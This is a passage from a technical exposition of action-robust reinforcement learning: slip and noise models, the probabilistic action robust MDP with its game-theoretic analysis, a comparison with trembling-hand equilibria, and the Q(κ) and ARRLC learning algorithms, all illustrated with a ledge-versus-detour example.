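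The difference comes from how often the agent executes exactly the action it intended. With occasional slips, this happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the intended action itself has to be good. With Gaussian noise it almost never happens, so the noisy actions around the intended one only have to be good on average.

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) bounds how much the designer can lose by training a policy with noise and then turning the noise off. If a change in the agent's actions changes its return by at most $K$ times the size of the change, and an action has $n$ components, then the policy that is best with noise falls short of the best noise-free policy by at most $2K\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$ once the noise is off. The paper also constructs a case where the shortfall is at least $0.28K\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$,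 so the loss can grow in proportion to the noise. The bound is of little use at a cliff edge, where $K$ is very large because a tiny change of action can make an enormous difference to the return.

Less noise reduces the loss but slows learning. Montenegro and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed. Halving $\sigma$ multiplies this bound by 16, or by 4 if the rewards and transitions vary smoothly enough with the action, though the increase in practice may be smaller.

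*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the question to agents that must also keep a cost below a limit. In its experiments with action noise, the differences in performance and cost between noisy and noise-free behaviour grew with $\sigma$. The cost measured during noisy training can therefore be a poor estimate of the cost after deployment.

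### Tests on Atari games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues also tested their two approaches with neural networks in place of tables. For discrete actions, they chose five Atari games because a wrong move can end the game abruptly, as on the cliff. The baseline was Double DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. The slip probability was 0.01 in training and 0.001 in evaluation. For continuous actions, they used six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, most of which involve making a simulated body walk or run. The baseline was DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values. They trained with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.2$, evaluated without noise, and averaged over ten runs. In both cases they changed only the update rules and did no further tuning.

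These are the evaluation scores from 2019. For the Atari games, the ± figures are 90% confidence intervals.

| Task | Baseline | Expected | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 ± 14 | 390 ± 5 | 392 ± 5 |
| Fishing Derby | −37 ± 15 | −19 ± 34 | −3 ± 19 |
| Frostbite | 1720 ± 191 | 1638 ± 292 | 2686 ± 278 |
| Qbert | 15627 ± 497 | 15780 ± 206 | 16082 ± 338 |
| Riverraid | 9049 ± 443 | 9491 ± 802 | 12846 ± 241 |
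| Ant | 1611 ± 120 | 1924 ± 126 | 1754 ± 184 |
| HalfCheetah | 2729 ± 936 | 3147 ± 986 | 4579 ± 298 |
| Hopper | 3099 ± 113 | 3071 ± 50 | 3037 ± 78 |
| Humanoid | 1688 ± 223 | 1994 ± 389 | 2154 ± 408 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 999 ± 2 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Walker | 3031 ± 298 | 3315 ± 147 | 3501 ± 240 |

During training, with the noise on, the Surrogate version beat the baseline on all eleven tasks. This is roughly as expected, since only the Surrogate version was optimising for the noise. In evaluation it scored higher on nine tasks, but its lead was larger than the combined ± figures only on Frostbite, Riverraid and HalfCheetah. It scored slightly lower on Breakout and Hopper.

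The reason it did better is less clear. On the Atari games, the Expected and Surrogate versions have the same ideal policy, yet their scores on Riverraid differ by more than 3,000 points, and on Frostbite the Expected version did slightly worse than the baseline. So allowing for slips can't explain the whole gain, and some of it must come from how well a network learns from each kind of record. The deep Surrogate version was also the simple one, without the repair that makes convergence provable.

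On the MuJoCo tasks, every version scored higher with the noise turned off, although this isn't guaranteed for Gaussian noise. For instance, the Surrogate version's score on HalfCheetah rose from 3848 to 4579. Rewards that dip exactly at the agent's intended action may be uncommon in tasks like these.

### When the slip rate is a guess

With exploration, the designer sets $\alpha$ and $\pi_0$, so knows them exactly. With a worn motor, someone has to estimate them, and underestimating $\alpha$ can reduce the reward by a different amount than overestimating it. In the two-route problem, an agent that plans for $\alpha=0.02$ takes the ledge. If the true value is 0.1, it earns 4.67 on average instead of a possible 7.73. An agent that plans for 0.1 but never slips earns 8 instead of a possible 10.

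## An adversary takes over with a fixed probability: the probabilistic action robust model

A designer may know how often a motor slips but not which way. The uniform distribution in the previous section is a guess, and the guess matters in the two-route problem because nearly all the danger comes from one wrong move on the ledge. Tessler and colleagues replace the guess with an adversary in their probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP). The designer still supplies a fixed slip probability $\alpha$, but the adversary chooses the action when the agent slips.

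### The model and its game

If the agent follows $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the executed action in state $s$ comes from the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

This is the mixture that Shani and colleagues studied, with the adversary's policy in place of the fixed $\pi_0$. The agent looks for the policy with the best return against the worst adversary:

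$$\pi^*_\alpha\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\bar\pi}\;R\big((1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\bar\pi\big).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is an ordinary MDP, and at $\alpha=1$ the agent's choices have no effect. For values in between, the adversary knows the agent's policy and the current state, but an independent coin flip at each step determines whether it acts. It therefore can't save its interventions for dangerous states such as the top of the staircase.

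The probability $\alpha$ acts as an upper limit on how often the agent slips. An adversary that acts with probability $\alpha$ can imitate one that acts less often by sometimes choosing whatever the agent would have chosen. A policy's guaranteed return at $\alpha$ therefore also holds for every smaller slip probability, even one that varies from state to state, and for every way of slipping. So the guaranteed return never falls when slips become rarer, although the actual return under a particular kind of random slip can fall, as the counterexample of Shani and colleagues showed.

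To turn the model into a zero-sum Markov game, let both players choose from the agent's action set at the same moment. If the agent picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the reward and the transition probabilities are

$$r_\alpha(s,a,b)=\alpha\,r(s,b)+(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a),$$
$$P_\alpha(s'\mid s,a,b)=\alpha\,P(s'\mid s,b)+(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Any pair of policies earns the same expected return in this game as in the PR-MDP, so everything known about zero-sum Markov games carries over. In particular, the game has a value, and each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. (Tessler and colleagues assume finitely many states. They allow continuous actions, provided that the action set is closed and bounded and that rewards and transitions change continuously with the action, so that a best and a worst action exist.)

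The general theory leaves open whether those policies have to be mixed, but there is an intuitive reason to think they don't. *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (2019) describes "random-turn" games, in which two players move a token around a graph and a biased coin decides before each turn who moves it. The players of a PR-MDP choose before the coin lands instead of after, but this makes no difference, because a choice counts only if the coin favours the player who made it. Each player can therefore choose as if the turn were its own, and since only one player moves at a time, neither has to outguess the other. Grand-Clément notes that discounted games in which a single player controls each state always have deterministic optimal policies that don't depend on the past.

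### Why the game splits in two

The same conclusion follows from a short calculation, which also gives the equation for the value. Take any guess $V$ for the values of later states, and write

$$Q_V(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Shapley's equation requires solving a matrix game in each state, where the payoff for the pair $(a,b)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Putting in the definitions of $r_\alpha$ and $P_\alpha$ and collecting terms gives

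$$r_\alpha(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\alpha(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')=(1-\alpha)\,Q_V(s,a)+\alpha\,Q_V(s,b).$$

No term contains both $a$ and $b$. If the players randomise, the agent's mixture affects only the average in the first term, and the adversary's mixture affects only the average in the second. The agent maximises one, the adversary minimises the other, and the order in which they do so is irrelevant. As in an ordinary MDP, mixing actions gains nothing over the best one, so each player can do its part with a single action. Writing $T$ for the operation that turns one guess into the next,

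$$TV(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q_V(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q_V(s,b).$$

(In their appendix, Tessler and colleagues leave out $\gamma$ at this step. It has to be there, since without it the repeated calculation need not converge.)

On the ledge of the two-route problem, with $\alpha=0.1$, the matrix game looks like this. The entries are the agent's expected payoffs.

| | Adversary picks forward | Adversary picks sideways |
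|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks forward** | 10 | −1 |
| **Agent picks sideways** | −89 | −100 |

The agent gets 99 more by going forward than by going sideways, whichever column the adversary picks. The adversary lowers the agent's payoff by 11 if it picks sideways, whichever row the agent picks. In matching pennies, by contrast, each player's better choice depends on the other's.

The rest of the argument extends this from one step to the whole problem. Applying $T$ shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so there is exactly one solution $V^*_\alpha$ to

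$$V^*_\alpha(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q^*_\alpha(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q^*_\alpha(s,b),$$

where $Q^*_\alpha$ is $Q_V$ for $V=V^*_\alpha$. Let the agent always take the maximising action and the adversary the minimising one. Against this adversary, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, and $V^*_\alpha$ solves its Bellman equation. No other policy can earn the agent more, even one that randomises or remembers the past. The same reasoning applies to the adversary. The two deterministic policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and strong duality holds even if neither player may randomise.

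This proof relies on discounting, which the two-route problem doesn't have. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, prove the same result for a finite horizon without discounting. They work backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters and the split is obvious. At earlier steps, the players don't yet know which state comes next, but the adversary doesn't need a different plan for each possibility, because the plan built up so far is already the worst one from every later state. The split therefore holds at these steps too, with Q-values that can differ from step to step.

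### What α changes

For given Q-values, $\alpha$ does not affect which action is best. It multiplies the maximum but does not appear inside it, so an agent that slips 99% of the time should pick the same action as one that slips 1% of the time. An agent with only one decision to make should therefore ignore the adversary, which is a little surprising in a model meant to make agents careful.

The carefulness comes in through the values of later states. Rearranging the equation for the value gives

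$$V^*_\alpha(s)=\max_a Q^*_\alpha(s,a)-\alpha\Big[\max_a Q^*_\alpha(s,a)-\min_b Q^*_\alpha(s,b)\Big].$$

The adversary lowers each state's value by $\alpha$ times the gap between the values of its best and worst actions. The agent therefore tries to stay out of states where a wrong move would do a lot of harm, but once it is in one, it can only choose the best action, which the adversary may still override. The equation for random slips has the same structure, with an average over $\pi_0$ in place of the minimum.

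In the two-route problem, the gap at the second step is 110 on the ledge and 2 on the detour. The values are

$$\text{ledge: } 10-110\alpha,\qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 8-2\alpha,$$

and they are equal at $\alpha=1/54$, or about 0.0185. With uniform slips the agent switched routes at 1/27, exactly twice this rate. A uniform slip between two actions picks the right one half the time, while the adversary never does, so here an adversary with slip probability $\alpha$ does as much harm as uniform slips with probability $2\alpha$.

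The difference between random and adversarial slips grows with the number of actions. In cliff walking, an agent that slips with probability 0.1 in one of four directions, chosen uniformly at random, has about a 22% chance of stepping off somewhere along ten squares of the edge. If an adversary picks the direction of every slip, the chance is about 65%.

For any $\alpha$ between 1/54 and 1/27, the two models of slipping recommend different routes in the two-route problem.

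| Slip probability | Who picks the slip | Ledge | Detour | Better route | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | uniform chance | 8.35 | 7.97 | ledge | 8.34 |
| 0.03 | adversary | 6.70 | 7.94 | detour | 7.90 |
| 0.1 | uniform chance | 4.50 | 7.90 | detour | 7.73 |
| 0.1 | adversary | −1.00 | 7.80 | detour | 6.92 |

The last entry is $0.9\cdot 7.8+0.1\cdot(-1)=6.92$, since the adversary uses a slip at the start to put the agent on the ledge. If $\alpha$ were below 1/54, the ledge would be better for the agent than the detour, so the adversary would push the agent onto the detour instead.

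An agent that takes the ledge anyway earns −1 against this adversary at $\alpha=0.1$, so choosing the detour improves its worst case by 7.92. If no slips happen, the detour earns 2 less than the ledge. For $\alpha$ above 1/54, the robust agent's value at the start is $8-108\alpha^2$, while an agent that always takes the ledge gets $10-110\alpha$. The robust agent falls only if it slips twice in a row, first onto the ledge and then off it.

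A bound similar to the one on the bias from random slips limits how much return the agent gives up for robustness. Let $L$ now be the largest gap between the best and the worst action in any state, measured with the slip-free Q-values. An agent that follows the slip-free optimal policy loses at most $\alpha L/(1-\gamma)$ to the adversary. The robust policy does at least as well against the adversary, and better still when nobody interferes, so its return without slips is also within $\alpha L/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. When there is a cliff nearby and $\gamma$ is close to 1, this bound can be far too large to be reassuring.

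### Two ways to compute the equilibrium

If the designer knows the rewards and transitions, the simplest method is to apply $T$ over and over. Tessler and colleagues concentrate on policy iteration instead, because it is closer to how the usual deep learning methods for robot control work. (Learning without a known model, and training neural networks to play the two roles, are subjects for later sections.)

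Their first algorithm, Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration, starts from any adversary policy $\bar\pi_0$ and alternates between two stages:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy $\pi_k$ against it. This is the surrogate MDP of the previous section with $\bar\pi_k$ in place of $\pi_0$, so any MDP solver will do.
2. Compute the values $v_k$ of the pair $(\pi_k,\bar\pi_k)$. In every state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest $r(s,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b)\,v_k(s')$.

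The split reduces the second stage to finding a minimum, whereas in an ordinary two-player Markov game that stage would require solving a matrix game in every state.

In the two-route problem with $\alpha=0.1$, suppose the adversary starts out harmless, picking the ledge at the start and "forward" everywhere else. The agent's best reply is the ledge, which earns 10. The adversary then switches to "sideways" on both routes and to the detour at the start, since the detour is currently worth less (8 against 10). The agent replies by taking the detour itself and earns 7.8. The ledge is now worth only −1, so the adversary switches its choice at the start to the ledge. The agent stays with the detour and earns 6.92, and neither player then has a reason to change its policy.

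The returns 10, 7.8 and 6.92 fall towards the value of the game from above. This always happens, because the agent plays its best reply to each adversary, and the best reply to a poor adversary earns at least as much as the best reply to a good one. The intermediate returns are therefore not guarantees. The policy in the first round earns 10 against the current adversary but would earn −1 against the worst one.

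The second algorithm, Soft Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration, moves the adversary only part of the way. It uses a method called a Frank-Wolfe update, which computes the gradient of the return with respect to the adversary's policy, finds the valid policy that points furthest in the direction of lower return, and mixes a little of it in:

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k+\eta\,\bar\pi',\qquad 0<\eta\le1.$$

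Tessler and colleagues prove that this method finds the same policy $\bar\pi'$ that the first algorithm finds by minimising in each state. With $\eta=1$, the two algorithms are identical.

For any $\eta$, the largest error in the value shrinks at a guaranteed rate:

$$\|v_{k}-V^*_\alpha\|_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-V^*_\alpha\|_\infty .$$

The rate $(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta$ is a weighted average because the adversary puts weight $1-\eta$ on its old policy and $\eta$ on its new one. If it kept the old policy, the error would stay the same. If it switched completely, the result would be at least as good as one application of $T$, which cuts the error to $\gamma$ times its size. The agent can't gain from the mixing, because it has to use one policy against both parts. With $\gamma=0.9$, switching completely each round halves the error in at most 7 rounds, while mixing with $\eta=0.1$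 may take 69.

Tessler and colleagues think the slower version is probably less sensitive to errors, by analogy with a similar method for a single agent, but they leave the analysis to future work. They also point out that a small change in the adversary can produce an abrupt change in the agent. With $\alpha=0.1$ in the two-route problem, the agent leaves the ledge as soon as the adversary's probability of picking "sideways" passes about 0.185. If this probability starts at 0 and $\eta=0.1$, it is 0.1 after one update and 0.19 after two, so the agent changes routes after the second update. In a larger problem, the agent would then stop visiting most of the states it was visiting before, and an algorithm that learned its values from those visits would have poor estimates for the new states.

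Tessler and colleagues describe both algorithms as converging to the unique Nash equilibrium, but only the value is unique. At $\alpha=1/54$, for example, both routes are optimal, and so is choosing between them at random.

Still, in a PR-MDP with $\alpha<1$, a policy that is a best reply to an equilibrium adversary in every state is robust, because it has to take an action that maximises $Q^*_\alpha$ in every state. So when the first algorithm stops changing the adversary, the agent's current policy is safe to use. In other games, a best reply to an equilibrium adversary can be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, for example, always showing heads is a best reply to the adversary's equilibrium policy, because every policy does equally well against an even mixture, but an opponent who notices can win every time.

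### The same model as a robust MDP

One can also describe the adversary as choosing the environment instead of an action. If $\sigma$ is any mixed policy for the adversary, it produces an MDP with

$$P_\sigma(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\sigma(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b),$$
$$r_\sigma(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\sigma(b\mid s)\,r(s,b).$$

Letting $\sigma$ range over all mixed policies gives the uncertainty set. This set is convex because a mixture of two mixed policies is another mixed policy, and rectangular because the adversary chooses separately in each state. The agent's robust policy for the PR-MDP is also its robust policy for this set.

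The equivalence requires the same $\sigma$ to determine both the transitions and the rewards. Tessler and colleagues don't state this condition when they write the equivalence down, and they minimise over a set of transitions and a set of rewards as if the adversary could choose from each independently. Suppose one action gives no reward now and leads to a state worth 10, while another gives a reward of 10 now and leads to a state worth 0. Without discounting, both actions are worth 10, so a slip to either is harmless and the current state is worth 10 for any $\alpha$. An adversary that could combine the first action's reward with the second action's destination would make every slip worth 0, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the current state would seem to be worth only 9.

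In this uncertainty set, one choice by the adversary changes the outcomes of all the agent's actions in a state. The agent still doesn't need to randomise, although Grand-Clément shows that sets of this kind can make it necessary. The adversary's term in the formula is the same for every action $a$, so it lowers all their values by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

An advantage of this model is that the designer doesn't have to write down an uncertainty set. Robust MDPs usually require a set of plausible transition probabilities for every state, and it is often unclear where to get them. Here a single number, $\alpha$, generates the whole set. Tessler and colleagues mention that $\alpha$ could also vary between states, and the split still works if it does. If the agent in the two-route problem slips with probability 0.01 on the ledge, perhaps because there is a handrail,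 and 0.1 elsewhere, the ledge is worth 8.9 and the detour 7.8, so the agent takes the ledge.

In return for this convenience, the model can't represent every kind of disturbance, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in general terms, because the adversary can cause only what some available action would cause. In the two-route problem, it can't throw the agent off the ledge from the starting position, because no action there does that. If somebody bumps into a walking robot, the model covers the bump only if the robot's own motors could have produced a similar movement.

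The list of available actions therefore affects how much harm the adversary can do. An extra action never hurts the agent in an ordinary MDP, because the agent can ignore it, but in a PR-MDP the adversary may use it. If the detour also has a "jump" action with a reward of −100, the detour is worth $8-108\alpha$, which is less than the ledge's $10-110\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ below 1. At $\alpha=0.1$ the robust agent switches back to the ledge to avoid an action it would never choose itself. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the motors could really produce a jump by accident. The only ways to reflect doubt about that in the model are to delete the action or lower $\alpha$ on the detour.

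The model also assumes that slips are independent. A motor that jams usually stays jammed for a while, but with $\alpha=0.1$ the model gives ten slips in a row a probability of one in ten billion. A robust policy may therefore be badly prepared for a failure that lasts. *The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control* (2026) studies a variant of random-turn games that comes closer to lasting failures. When the token first reaches a node, chance decides which player controls that node for the rest of the game. This game can be rewritten as an ordinary stochastic game, but the result is exponentially larger because the state has to record which player controls each visited node. The PR-MDP needs no such record because its slips are independent, so its state space stays small.

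### How far behaviour can stray from the policy

Another way to limit an adversary is to say how different the executed policy $\tilde\pi$ may be from the intended one. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(\pi,\tilde\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\tilde\pi(a\mid s)|.$$

The total variation distance between two policies is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. Liu and colleagues point out that slips with probability $\alpha$ put the executed policy at a distance of at most $\alpha$ from the intended policy. The slip set, which is all the executed policies the adversary can produce, therefore lies inside the total variation ball of radius $\alpha$.

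If the agent's policy is deterministic, the two sets are identical. A policy within distance $\alpha$ of "always forward" must go forward with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the adversary can distribute the remaining probability among the actions in any way by choosing what happens in a slip.

If the agent randomises, the slip set is smaller than the total variation ball. Suppose the agent goes left or right with equal probability and $\alpha=0.1$. At worst, every slip sends it left, which raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to $0.9\cdot0.5+0.1=0.55$. The ball allows anything up to 0.6. Half of the slips change nothing because the agent was going left anyway, whereas the ball allows the full 0.1 of probability to move from right to left.

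This difference changes neither the equation for the value nor the best deterministic policy. Allowing the whole ball can only make the adversary stronger, so the agent can't get more than $(1-\alpha)\max_aQ+\alpha\min_bQ$ in any state. But the agent can get this much by always taking the best action, since the two sets are the same for a deterministic policy. A designer can therefore also read $\alpha$ as a limit on how far the robot's behaviour in each state may differ from its policy, without supposing that anything takes over the controls.

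### Compared with Selten's trembling hand

The mixture $(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\bar\pi$ has the same form as Selten's, and the agent in a PR-MDP allows for its own later slips, as players do in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán calls the link between trembling-hand perfection and robustness to noise in carrying out actions a "structural analogy", meaning that the two have the same form but not necessarily the same solutions, and this caution is justified for the PR-MDP.

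In Selten's model every player slips, and the slips have no purpose. In a PR-MDP only the agent slips. The adversary's only role is to choose those slips, and it makes no mistakes itself. Selten lets the slip probability go to zero and keeps only the limit, while the designer of a PR-MDP fixes $\alpha$ and wants the best policy for that $\alpha$. The agent's best policy in a PR-MDP can therefore be the detour at $\alpha=0.1$, although the agent takes the ledge in the only perfect equilibrium of the two-route problem.

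The mistakes also differ. Myerson's proper equilibrium makes the most harmful mistakes the least likely, while the PR-MDP assigns all of the probability of a mistake to the most harmful one. This would be an odd description of human error, but the adversary is there to provide a guarantee.

Selten's slips reach every part of a game, so they expose every foolish plan. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) uses the simplest version of these slips, in which every action keeps the same small minimum probability. The adversary in a PR-MDP visits only the places useful to it, so foolish plans elsewhere can stay unexposed. At $\alpha=0.01$ it does expose the plan to go sideways on the detour, because it pushes the agent there and the plan lowers the agent's return by about 0.02.

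But suppose there is also a flight of stairs at the start, where going forward earns 7 and going sideways earns 5, and let $\alpha=0.1$. The agent chooses the detour and the adversary chooses the ledge, so neither takes the stairs. Planning to go sideways on the stairs doesn't lower the agent's return, even in the worst case, because the ledge is still the better choice for the adversary. A method that only maximises the robust return from the start might therefore settle on such a plan. Solving the equation for $V^*_\alpha$ in every state avoids this, because it finds the best action on the stairs too.

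The two models come closest when $\alpha$ shrinks to zero and several slip-free policies are tied. Raise the detour's reward for going forward from 8 to 10. Without slips, both routes are now worth 10 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With an adversary they are worth

$$\text{ledge: } 10-110\alpha,\qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 10-4\alpha,$$

so the detour is better for every positive $\alpha$, however small. In the original problem, a small enough $\alpha$ brought the agent back to the ledge, because the ledge paid 2 more. Here there is no such advantage, and the detour remains the choice all the way to the limit.

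In general, when $\alpha$ is very small, a policy $\pi$ that is optimal without slips has a robust value of approximately

$$V^*(s_0)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\max_aQ^*(s_t,a)-\min_bQ^*(s_t,b)\Big)\Big],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $Q^*$ contains the slip-free Q-values. Among tied policies, the limit favours the one that passes through the smallest total of gaps between best and worst actions. In the modified problem the total is 110 for the ledge and 4 for the detour.

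Selten's definition doesn't break this tie. It allows different slip probabilities at different decision points, and a route needs only one suitable sequence of slips to qualify. If the agent slips with probability $\alpha$ on the detour but only $\alpha^2$ on the ledge, the ledge is worth $10-110\alpha^2$ and the detour $10-4\alpha$, so the ledge is better when $\alpha$ is below about 0.036. Both routes are therefore perfect in Selten's sense, but only the detour is optimal against an adversary with the same slip probability everywhere.

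## Learning the robust policy from samples: Q(κ) and ARRLC

Solving the equation for $V^*_\alpha$ directly requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn the robust policy using only a record of what it did and what happened next, preferably without being attacked while it learns.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, show that the attacks are unnecessary. They had in mind systems such as power grids and traffic networks, where attacks are rare and nobody wants to wait for enough of them to learn from. Their algorithm, Q(κ), is Q-learning with a different target. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it shifts $Q(s,a)$ a little way towards

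$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

A table of Q-values that matches this target on average in every state also solves the PR-MDP of Tessler and colleagues, which appeared the same year. Replacing the minimum with an average over $\pi_0$ gives the "Expected" algorithm for random slips.

The idea is older than either paper. Chris Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning (2003) already mixed the maximum and the minimum, with a weight β where the formula above has $\alpha$. Klima and colleagues describe Q(κ) as comparable to it and as one example of a more general "κ-operator". The general version allows any number of possible controllers $\sigma_i$, each in charge with its own probability $p_i(s)$:

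$$V(s)=\sum_i p_i(s)\sum_a\sigma_i(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

One controller is the agent, and the others might be an attacker and a random fault. A designer can therefore plan for both at once, and can model either as more likely in some states than in others.

### Learning without attacks

An attack in this model is one of the agent's own actions, taken at a bad moment. If the agent knows what happens when it steps sideways on the ledge, it can work out what an adversary would do there and how much that would reduce its return. So $\alpha$ appears only in the calculation, and the data need not contain any attacks. The agent and the adversary can also share one table of Q-values, which the agent maximises and the adversary minimises.

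However, the agent has to make the mistakes itself. Take the two-route problem with $\alpha=0.1$, and suppose the agent has learned everything except what "sideways" does on the ledge, so that table entry is still at its initial value of 0. The target for choosing the ledge is then $0.9\cdot10+0.1\cdot0=9$, which is higher than the detour's 7.8. If each update moves a Q-value a tenth of the way to its target, the first fall lowers the entry for "sideways" to −10 and the target for the ledge to 8. The detour looks better only after the second fall, which lowers them to −19 and 7.1. An ε-greedy agent occasionally falls by chance, but in a large problem it may take a very long time to make the mistake it needs to learn about.

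Klima and colleagues also propose Expected SARSA(κ), which accounts for the agent's exploration as well as attacks. It replaces the maximum in the target with the average Q-value under the agent's ε-greedy policy. Suppose the agent in the two-route problem explores at a rate of 0.03 and faces attacks with probability 0.01. With exploration alone, the ledge is worth 8.35 and the detour 7.97. With attacks alone, the ledge is worth 8.9 and the detour 7.98, so the ledge is better in either case. With both, the ledge is worth 7.27 and the detour 7.95, so Expected SARSA(κ) learns to take the detour, while Q(κ), which accounts only for attacks, learns to take the ledge.

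### What the algorithms converge to

For a fixed $\alpha$, Q(κ) converges with probability 1 to the robust Q-values $Q^*_\alpha$, provided that rewards are bounded and exploration and step sizes meet the usual conditions. The proof uses the fact that if no entry in a table changes by more than $x$, then its largest entry, its smallest entry, and a weighted average of the two each change by at most $x$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then shrinks the errors, just as in ordinary Q-learning.

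Expected SARSA(κ) also converges if its exploration rate stays fixed, but to values that include the reward lost to exploring. Klima and colleagues conjecture that it still converges when the exploration rate gradually falls to zero.

Q(κ) also provably converges to the ordinary optimal Q-values if $\alpha$ shrinks to zero during training. Its target differs from Q-learning's only by $\gamma\alpha$ times the gap in value between the best and worst actions in the next state, so the difference goes to zero as $\alpha$ does. The same holds for Expected SARSA(κ) if its exploration also goes to zero.

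### Two agents, one attack at a time

Klima and colleagues extend the method to two agents that share a reward and a single table $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$. An attack happens with probability $\alpha$ and hits one of the two agents, each with equal probability. For Q(κ), the value of the next state becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}Q+\frac{\alpha}{2}\min_{a_1}\max_{a_2}Q+\frac{\alpha}{2}\min_{a_2}\max_{a_1}Q.$$

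The same convergence argument works, because nesting maxima and minima can't magnify errors either.

In the second term of the two-agent Q(κ), the attacker picks $a_1$ and the healthy agent then picks the best reply, so the attacker moves first, although Klima and colleagues say they chose this order for an all-knowing attacker who moves last. Modeling an attacker who moves last would require $\max_{a_2}\min_{a_1}Q$, which is never larger than the value they use and can be much smaller. For example, if the agents earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 1 during an attack, but an attacker who moves last could hold them to 0. The two-agent Q(κ) can therefore overestimate returns under attacks that the healthy agent doesn't see coming.

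### Cliffs and puddles

Klima and colleagues tested their algorithms on cliff walking and on a "puddle world" in which two agents steer one robot across a grid, one moving it up and down and the other left and right. The rewards are the same as in cliff walking, with puddles in place of the cliff. All the algorithms explored at a rate of 0.1, and the new ones used $\alpha=0.1$. The experiments used no discounting, so the convergence proofs, which need $\gamma<1$, don't strictly cover them.

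In one set of tests, the agents trained with no disturbance, with random actions 10% of the time, or with attacks 10% of the time. Over the first 100 episodes, the new algorithms did better than Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they did better than Q-learning and SARSA, and at least as well as Expected SARSA. They did better early on even without attacks, probably because an agent that is still exploring makes mistakes often enough for caution to help.

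In a harder test, Klima and colleagues trained the algorithms for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then ran 50,000 more with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, setting $\alpha$ to the true probability each time. In the puddle world, Q(κ) beat the older algorithms over the whole range. On the cliff, SARSA and Expected SARSA were sometimes about as good. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sensible routes. The grid has only three rows above the cliff, and crossing along them takes 13, 15 or 17 moves, so algorithms that learn rather different values can still produce the same path.

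At an attack probability of 0.001, Q(κ) found a path through the puddle world that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. A small $\alpha$ breaks ties between equally short paths in favor of the safer one, without reducing performance when there are no attacks.

The designer's estimate of $\alpha$ need not be exact. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 in training, the new algorithms still beat the others in most cases when the true attack probability was higher or lower, although they did about as well as SARSA on the cliff task.

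### Optimistic agent, pessimistic adversary

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), has a bound on the number of episodes it needs. After every episode, it also outputs a bound on how far its current policy could be from the best one. Unlike a guarantee of convergence in the limit, these bounds help a designer decide when to stop training.

The setting is a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, in which each episode starts from the same state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. ARRLC counts how often each action has led to each next state, and uses these counts to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities. Working backwards from the last step, it then computes two Q-values for every action:

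$$Q^{+}_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{+}_{h+1}(s')+\theta_h(s,a),$$
$$Q^{-}_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{-}_{h+1}(s')-\theta_h(s,a).$$

The hats mark estimates, $h$ is the step within the episode, and $\theta$ is a margin for error that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. So $Q^+$ is an optimistic value and $Q^-$ a pessimistic one. (ARRLC also stops them from leaving the range of possible returns.)

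The agent's policy $\pi$ takes the action with the highest $Q^+$, and the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ takes the action with the lowest $Q^-$. The two values of a state are

$$V^{\pm}_h(s)=(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pm}_h(s,\pi(s))+\alpha\,Q^{\pm}_h(s,\bar\pi(s)).$$

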